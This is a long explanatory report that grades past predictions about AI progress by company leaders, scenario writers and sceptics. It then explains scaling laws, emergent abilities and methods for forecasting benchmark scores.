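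When a longer history of scores exists, how forecasters extrapolate the trend matters as much as whether they use it. Todd says he had not appreciated that, near the bottom of a benchmark's scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who treats the rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two percentage points, and adds two more for the next period, will guess too low on almost any new and difficult test.

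## What company leaders, scenario writers and sceptics predicted

The best-known predictions about AI come from interviews, essays and social media posts, which don't include resolution criteria, so graders have to decide what a prediction meant when they already know what happened. With that caveat, company leaders have mostly predicted advances too early, by months for software and by years for self-driving cars. A scenario from 2021 got much of the next three years right. Sceptics have been right about some deadlines but badly wrong about mathematics.

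### What counts as 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025), published the same week, omitted the "might" and reported him as saying that AI would write all code by the following March.

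The deadline for Amodei's 90% prediction was September 2025, but he hadn't specified whose code he meant or which code counted. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumed he meant Anthropic's own code and estimated the share about seven months after the prediction. Its estimates rely partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. "Merged" code is code that programmers have accepted into a shared codebase.

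| Which code | Share written by AI, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| Merged code, a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone ran once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% |
| Merged code, all of Anthropic | About 50% |

If he meant all professional programming, the prediction looks worse. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged it nowhere near coming true across the industry. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

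By March 2026 some of the mockery had faded. A blogger who had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it guessed in *Claim Chowder* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that AI was by then producing at least 90% of new lines of code. Lines are a poor measure, since a short script can generate thousands of them, but counting them is a natural reading of "90 percent of the code".

Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of Amodei's prediction to come true nine to fifteen months after he made it. It also suggested reading his "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

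Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a safer prediction in April 2025. He said AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project in the next year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). This is almost impossible to mark wrong, because it is hedged twice and "half the development" is undefined.

### Deadlines that keep moving

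For a decade, Elon Musk has been promising self-driving cars within a year or two. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none had by then. In April 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. That forecast had a lead time of at most 20 months, and at the end of 2020 Tesla had no robotaxi service. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that Tesla still wasn't operating a service in the sense that Google's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox were.

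Musk's predictions about AI in general have moved in the same way. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor, who publishes a yearly list of AI predictions on the discussion site LessWrong as jessicata, graded this mostly false but noted that AI systems' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

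Someone who predicts every year that an event will happen "next year" will eventually be right if it ever happens, and people may remember only that year's prediction. A fair score counts every year. If a forecaster gives a 90% probability five years in a row and the event occurs in the fifth, their average Brier score is 0.65.

Even when robotaxis are in service, people can dispute whether a prediction of driverless cars has come true, because the cars sometimes rely on remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent confirmation requests to remote staff. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks has a grading category, "hemming and hawing", for technologies that appear to work without people but depend on human help that the companies don't disclose. A forecaster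 who predicts "cars without drivers" needs to say beforehand whether remote staff count as drivers.

### A scenario from 2021

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He meant it as one plausible path and didn't expect every detail to come true. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a reader of the story, graded 35 of its predictions for the first three years.

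| Year | Lead time | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Up to 17 months | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 17–29 months | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 29–41 months | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The middle row falls almost entirely within the range of 18 to 36 months, and only one in ten of its predictions was clearly wrong. That is probably a better record than most of the tournament forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had, although their questions were much narrower. The share that was clearly wrong rose to almost a third for 2024.

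The grades are rough, because the reader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions were easy, such as "The hype is building" for 2022. To allow for this, the reader also rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and every clear miss was rated at least 3. One of the predictions rated most impressive was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations. The reader first checked this against a model trained with less than a tenth of that number, and a commenter then suggested a closer match.

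In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with an editor. He had foreseen that developers would get better answers by letting models write notes to themselves and by having several copies check one another's work. He had also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He predicted new chip factories too early, and was largely wrong that AI propaganda would flourish and push political groups onto separate internets. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, but they came in 2022. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users for 2026, and says there are already billions.

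The essay challenges critics to produce their own trajectory from 2021 that is as detailed and more accurate. The demand is reasonable but doesn't address selection bias. Readers went back to this essay because it had turned out well, and they would probably have forgotten a bad one.

### What a pace of 65% means

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a better test because it was well known before anyone could tell whether it would prove accurate. It uses the same year-by-year method and ends with AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027.

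When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they gave each measurable quantity a pace. A pace of 100% means that the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario has the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so simple division gives a pace of about 19%.

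The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and averaging by category, so that these didn't dominate, gave 58–66%, which the authors describe as roughly 65%. They prefer the lower figure because computing power is an input, and they are mainly unsure how much capability it produces. Their later overall estimate was about 75%, and Todd, citing one of their mid-2026 updates, gives a range of 70–90%.

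The results behind this average vary widely. The scenario has the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI found that the AI Digest respondents forecast $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, when the actual total was $30.4 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 104% of the pace in one version of the scenario's forecast and 66% of the pace in the version on the published graph, which contained an error.

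The lowest pace, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software, the quantity that matters most to the story. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors had overestimated this speed-up when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start, so progress measured from that original assumption looks tiny even though the speed-up grew at roughly the rate they expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speed-up directly. But he also said the figure meant progress was 17% *slower* than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%, so the authors' explanations of their percentage were inconsistent.

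It is also unclear whether a pace below 100% counts against the forecasters. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd calls it a modal forecast, the single most likely path, and notes that the authors' most likely date was earlier than their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the co-authors, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The scenario's title encouraged readers to mistake 2027 for the authors' firm date.

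The 2025 predictions were made less than nine months ahead and cover the least dramatic part of the scenario. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* contains two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that the first can come true without the second. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

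Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. Two years later, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics' predictions are harder to score because sceptics can say "not soon" without giving a date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, often argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but that claim has no deadline, so nobody can mark it right or wrong yet.

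Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted in 2025 that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet. One task was to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Taylor graded the prediction correct, judging that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, which involved reading comprehension. A commenter thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding task too, which would still leave Marcus right.

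Marcus did much worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Schmidt may have been a few months early, but his prediction was clearly not a fantasy, even though mathematicians may need years to confirm the Millennium Prize solution and "world-class mathematician" is a vague standard.

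Taylor herself was too sceptical. In 2023 she considered a puzzle in which the solver must produce a sequence of 20 words, with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. She thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably fail on a similar one that people find easy. She later graded this prediction false and attributed her error mainly to reasoning models. It is one of the few sceptical predictions made about two years ahead.

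Brooks has the longest record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time, but he judges that overall he was slightly too optimistic. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already published the key paper. Language models fit this well. The paper behind them appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT came out a month before his earliest date. But Brooks admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be and that he was lucky with the date.

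He was less successful in January 2024, when he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner" (Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024)). The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024 to $100 billion by July 2026. He gave no deadline and said only that a winter "may" come, so he can still claim that one is coming.

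### Company leaders compared with forecasters

Todd compared the LEAP panel's forecasts, a survey of AI researchers, *AI 2027* and his own published forecasts with 18 months of progress, up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen months.

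Many of his comparisons are of benchmark scores, which forecasters greatly underestimated, but others show smaller errors. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

The largest error was again in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. One prediction on Taylor's list was a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. If OpenAI's proof holds up, it came nine months after the end of 2025 and 28 years before the researchers'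 median date.

Todd chose the measures and graded his own forecasts. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that almost everyone underestimated AI fits the view he already held. But he reports that two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow, while the other three were within his stated range. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

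Whether his rule about company leaders holds depends heavily on which statements one collects. It fits Amodei's prediction about code, at least on Redwood Research's estimate of nine to fifteen months, but not Musk's predictions about robotaxis. The rule also gives very little guidance for forecasts two years ahead, because multiplying two years by one to three gives a range of two to six years.

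Anthropic made a prediction of that kind in 2025, when it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. One of Taylor's readers took this to mean only tasks that would take a prize winner hours or weeks, which is far less than making prize-winning discoveries. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write its own definition before giving a probability of about 6%.

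### Which predictions get graded

Eight of the eleven predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI, whereas forecasters in tournaments mostly underestimated it. Taylor points to a selection effect, in that people who volunteer striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Tournaments also include people who would never have posted a prediction.

People can also remember a forecaster as more accurate than he was. The Astral Codex Ten post says of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Forecasters also affect their own records by choosing which predictions to publish. Brooks recalls that in 2018, with Bitcoin above $12,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He has a better record because he left that prediction out, which he did because he knew little about the market.

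State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, guards against some of this by setting a threshold and a deadline for each prediction and never editing the wording afterwards. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. It grades its own predictions and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Its success rate ranges from 20% if those five count as misses to 70% if they count as hits.

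Commercial interest makes such judgements harder to trust. Redwood Research notes that Amodei has an incentive to suggest that AI is progressing quickly and that his prediction came true, though Anthropic also needs the public to trust what it says about AI's risks. Well-known sceptics also have reputations to protect. Redwood Research worried that criticising Amodei would discourage specific predictions, and promised to praise chief executives who make them. Critics could show that Amodei was wrong because he gave a number and a date, while Zuckerberg's "maybe half" attracted much less scrutiny.

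## Scaling laws and emergent abilities: why smooth training curves do not foretell skills

AI developers can predict a large language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, very accurately before they train it. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but the score on a particular task can stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise steeply. Even a forecaster who knew in 2021 exactly what loss the models of 2022 would reach would have had no reliable way to convert it into a score on MATH, the benchmark that forecasters in the 2021 contest underestimated most. Researchers disagree about whether these steep rises are real or result from how people score the tests. They have found ways to predict some of the rises, but only with information that nobody has two years ahead.

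### The formula for loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. This is the same logarithmic penalty used to score forecasters. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, data and training compute. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022):

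$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from its limited data.
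- The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly those two terms shrink.

Researchers obtain the five constants by training many models and finding the values that best fit the results. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They then used their results to choose the size and amount of training data for a model called Chinchilla, and researchers often call the formula "Chinchilla" too.

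*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web text, and gets E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and 0.353 for both exponents. The table applies these values to three invented models, with the usual approximation that training takes 6ND operations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
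|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.56 | 7.7% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.18 | 11.3% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.01 | 13.4% |

Each model uses 100 times the compute of the one above it. The first increase lowers the loss by almost 0.4 and the second by less than 0.2. No amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.87.

Developers use the formula mainly to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The two exponents are usually nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes, so a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its data. The formula can also predict the loss of a larger model trained in the same way. Sarma and colleagues consider the regularity of scaling laws one of the informative inputs for forecasting.

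The constants in a scaling law change with the training data. For the same compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply a best model size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of text and 73 billion on C4, although some of the difference may come from using two methods of estimation. Predictions also get worse the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' data well when fitted to all of it, but when fitted only to smaller runs, it predicted the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute between them grew.

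Even a perfect forecast of loss would be little help in predicting skills, because loss is an average over every token in the text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a subtraction. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 1 in 20,000 to getting them right every time, its loss falls by about 0.00001.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI extended this approach from loss to a test of skill. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both predictions.

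OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with the simpler formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$, in which $C$ is training compute and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. It fitted the formula to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very close to the actual loss.

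The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short programs in Python. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. It then looked at the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and found approximately that

$$-\,\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = gC^{-k},$$

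where $g$ and $k$ are positive constants. It extended this curve from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered the results before training finished. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Taking logarithms of success rates makes early progress visible, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. But a correct forecast of the average logarithm may still not determine the score. A model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has the same average logarithm as one that always solves the first and solves the second 1% of the time. Their expected scores are 10% and just over 50%.

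A bigger limitation is that the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so OpenAI could include only problems that every smaller model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It was therefore forecasting how fast a weak ability would improve, which is easier than forecasting when an ability that small models lack will appear.

OpenAI also reported a case where extrapolation failed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of these, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extending it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

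The two successful predictions are impressive, even though OpenAI graded them itself and chose which results to show. But unlike a forecaster looking two years ahead, OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4 would use and how it would be trained, and it had to wait no longer than one training run to see whether it was right.

### What counts as an emergent ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later papers start from, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, a model lacks an ability if it does about as well as random guessing. Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extending the scores of smaller models, whereas loss curves had stayed regular over more than seven orders of magnitude.

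One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The compute thresholds differed by a factor of five, so a forecaster could not have used one family's threshold to predict the other's.

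Experts can also easily misread a lack of improvement with scale, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance when shown a single example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later beat chance without that change.

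Wei and colleagues apply the same idea to techniques. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer improved results only for models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. A forecaster who had tried this technique on small models in 2021 would probably have dismissed it.

The thresholds also change over time. On MMLU, the exam benchmark in the 2021 contest, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Within a year or so, LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same test because it was trained on more text that had been better filtered.

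### The objection that the scoring rule creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If a task takes $L$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and the scorer accepts only a completely correct answer, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

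For a task with ten steps, this gives the following results.

| Chance that each step is right | Steps right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 out of 10 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 out of 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 out of 10 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 out of 10 | 90% |

The number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while accuracy on the whole task rises more than eightfold. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher who saw that score would easily conclude that the model lacks the ability.

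The paper tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the researchers counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they still required an exact match but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula implies.

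The researchers then examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none. For LaMDA, jumps on the multiple-choice metric disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. They also deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. As these networks grew, their average error in reconstructing a picture fell smoothly, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly.

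Chance may account for some of the reported cases too. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, BIG-Bench offers some 88,000 combinations in which to look for a jump. (The paper puts this at about a million, but its own figures do not multiply to that.)

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under one metric but rises steadily under a finer one. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what "present" means, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

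### What the objection leaves open

People who use AI systems often need the whole answer to be right. If a system reconciles a company's accounts in ten steps and gets nine right, someone still has to find the mistake, which may take as long as doing the work. Moving from 90% to 99% accuracy per step can turn a system that hardly anyone would use into one that does most of the job. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster should forecast the strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, even though its curve may be a misleading guide to what is happening inside the model.

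The smooth measure, success per step, can help forecast accuracy on a whole task, but small errors in the per-step estimate become larger errors in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects 95% success per step and the true figure is between 93% and 97%. Accuracy could then be anywhere from 48% to 74% on a ten-step task, and from 3% to 22% on a 50-step task.

The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. If a model gets every step right on the easy half of a set of ten-step problems, and 80% of the steps right on the other half, it averages 90% per step. The formula then gives an accuracy of 35%, but the model would complete 55% of the problems.

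Some sudden rises in score also remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared their loss with their scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

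Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule caused the threshold by rescoring the two exams with the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and with the Brier score. The threshold did not move. On their version of the Brier score, a model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75, and no model with a loss above 2.2 did better.

Scores climb gradually after the threshold rather than leaping, which helps a forecaster who has models on both sides of it. But 28 of the study's smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on all four tests while improving on the other eight. A forecaster with only those models would have seen no sign of the later gains on those four tests. Forecasters also cannot apply the loss figure of 2.2 to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it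 into tokens.

Research on small systems gives some further evidence that jumps in ability can be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. It is unclear how far either result applies to frontier models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests testing any claimed jump by checking whether it persists with other metrics, with other prompts and when easy and hard questions are scored separately, and whether the model's internal mechanism has changed.

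The objection's main weakness for forecasting is that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed existing models, including the largest in the family, so they already knew which jump they were trying to smooth out. A forecaster has to choose the metric, fit a curve to small models' results and extend it before the large model exists. OpenAI did this for HumanEval, on problems that its small models could sometimes solve. Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six of their emergent tasks improved in small models whose scores still looked random, but they wrote that this did not enable them to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

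### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though each question has one step and a fixed set of answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain this difficulty by tracing each stage of the score calculation for five model families on 12 benchmarks.

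1. The scorer starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. The scorer converts this logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
4. The model gets the point if the correct option has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise.

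At each stage they measured how closely results on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only about 40% did after the third stage, and the final stage lowered that share further. Using the Brier score did not help, because it is calculated after the correlation has already weakened.

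Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, with the rest going to other text. It gets the question right because the correct option is the most probable of the four. A larger model gives the correct option 5% but one tempting wrong option 6%, so it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the right answer has more than doubled. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, because models learn what kind of text belongs in the answer.

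A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, on each question. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is nearly as probable as the right one. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option, but they are not sure this can work, since the probability of a wrong option can vary by several orders of magnitude among models that give the right one the same probability.

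This bears on the record of human forecasters, because MMLU, which they underestimated in both 2022 and 2023, is a multiple-choice test. Even someone with the developers' own loss curves would have struggled to predict its scores, though that doesn't excuse an error of 14 points. Combining many benchmarks may help. The same paper cites work by Gadre and colleagues that found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks than in single ones.

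### Predicting hard tests from easier ones

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) offer a partial remedy. They replace loss entirely with the scores of models that other people have already trained.

1. They collect scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and a set of school mathematics problems.
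2. They apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated scores with a few combined ones. The first combined score, which they interpret as general capability, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brings this to about 97%.
3. They check that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within each family. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.
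4. They fit an S-shaped curve that relates capability to the score on a harder task, using only weaker models.
5. They calculate the capability of a stronger model from its standard benchmark scores and read off its predicted score on the harder task.

With a single capability score $S$, the third and fourth steps amount to

$$S = \theta \ln C + \nu \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = wS + b,$$

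where $P$ is the share of the harder task that a model gets right, and $\theta$ and $\nu$ differ between families. The second formula means that equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If a tenfold increase in compute takes a family of models from 2% to 10% on some task, the next tenfold increase should take it to 38% and the one after that to 77%. A straight line through the first two points would have given 18% and 26%.

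The paper reports that some supposedly emergent abilities follow such a curve and can be predicted from models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It also uses models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A typical family has only three to five models, so using many families gives far more points on the curve, which is especially helpful where the curve is steep.

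Small errors in very low scores can still change a forecast a lot. In the example above, the small model could easily score 1% or 3% on a 100-question test instead of 2%, which would change the forecast for the next tenfold increase from 38% to 55% or 29%, respectively.

The prediction for GPT-4 also depended on knowing GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks. The paper appeared in May 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release. Someone using the method in July 2022 would have had to guess those scores first. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU that month was far too low, and using it in the formula would have carried the error into the predictions for the agent tests. The researchers registered their fitted curves in advance so that later models could test them, but each such test can start only once the new model's scores on the simpler benchmarks are available.

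### Fine-tuning small models to expose a coming ability

The other remedy, fine-tuning, is for tasks on which small models still do no better than guessing. It means training a model further on examples of a particular task, which can bring out an ability the model would otherwise lack. Wei and colleagues mention, for example, that in one study training models to follow instructions helped only those with about 68 billion parameters or more, but that another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

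*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a forecasting method. The researchers fine-tune many small models on different amounts of task data. For each amount, they fit a line that is flat at first and then rises, to find the pre-training loss at which models begin to do better than guessing. They then fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, to show how that loss changes with the amount of data. Finally, they extend the curve down to almost no data to estimate the loss at which a model should manage the task from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning.

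Suppose that models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples begin to succeed at a loss of 2.6, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 2.5, and those fine-tuned on 100 at 2.4. If the pattern continued, a model fine-tuned on ten examples would begin to succeed at 2.3. The developer could then use an ordinary scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach that loss.

The method gives a forecaster something to measure where a plain scaling curve is flat. But the forecaster has to think of the ability first and collect examples of it, so the method can't reveal a skill that nobody is looking for. The forecaster also has to extend the curve beyond the data, and extend a second curve to get from loss to compute. Both results depend partly on the shape the researcher chose for the curve.

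### How far ahead the methods reach

The table sets out what someone would still need in order to use each method in October 2026 for a model of 2028.

| Method | What it predicts | What the forecaster still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law for loss | Average error in predicting text | The 2028 model's compute, data and training method |
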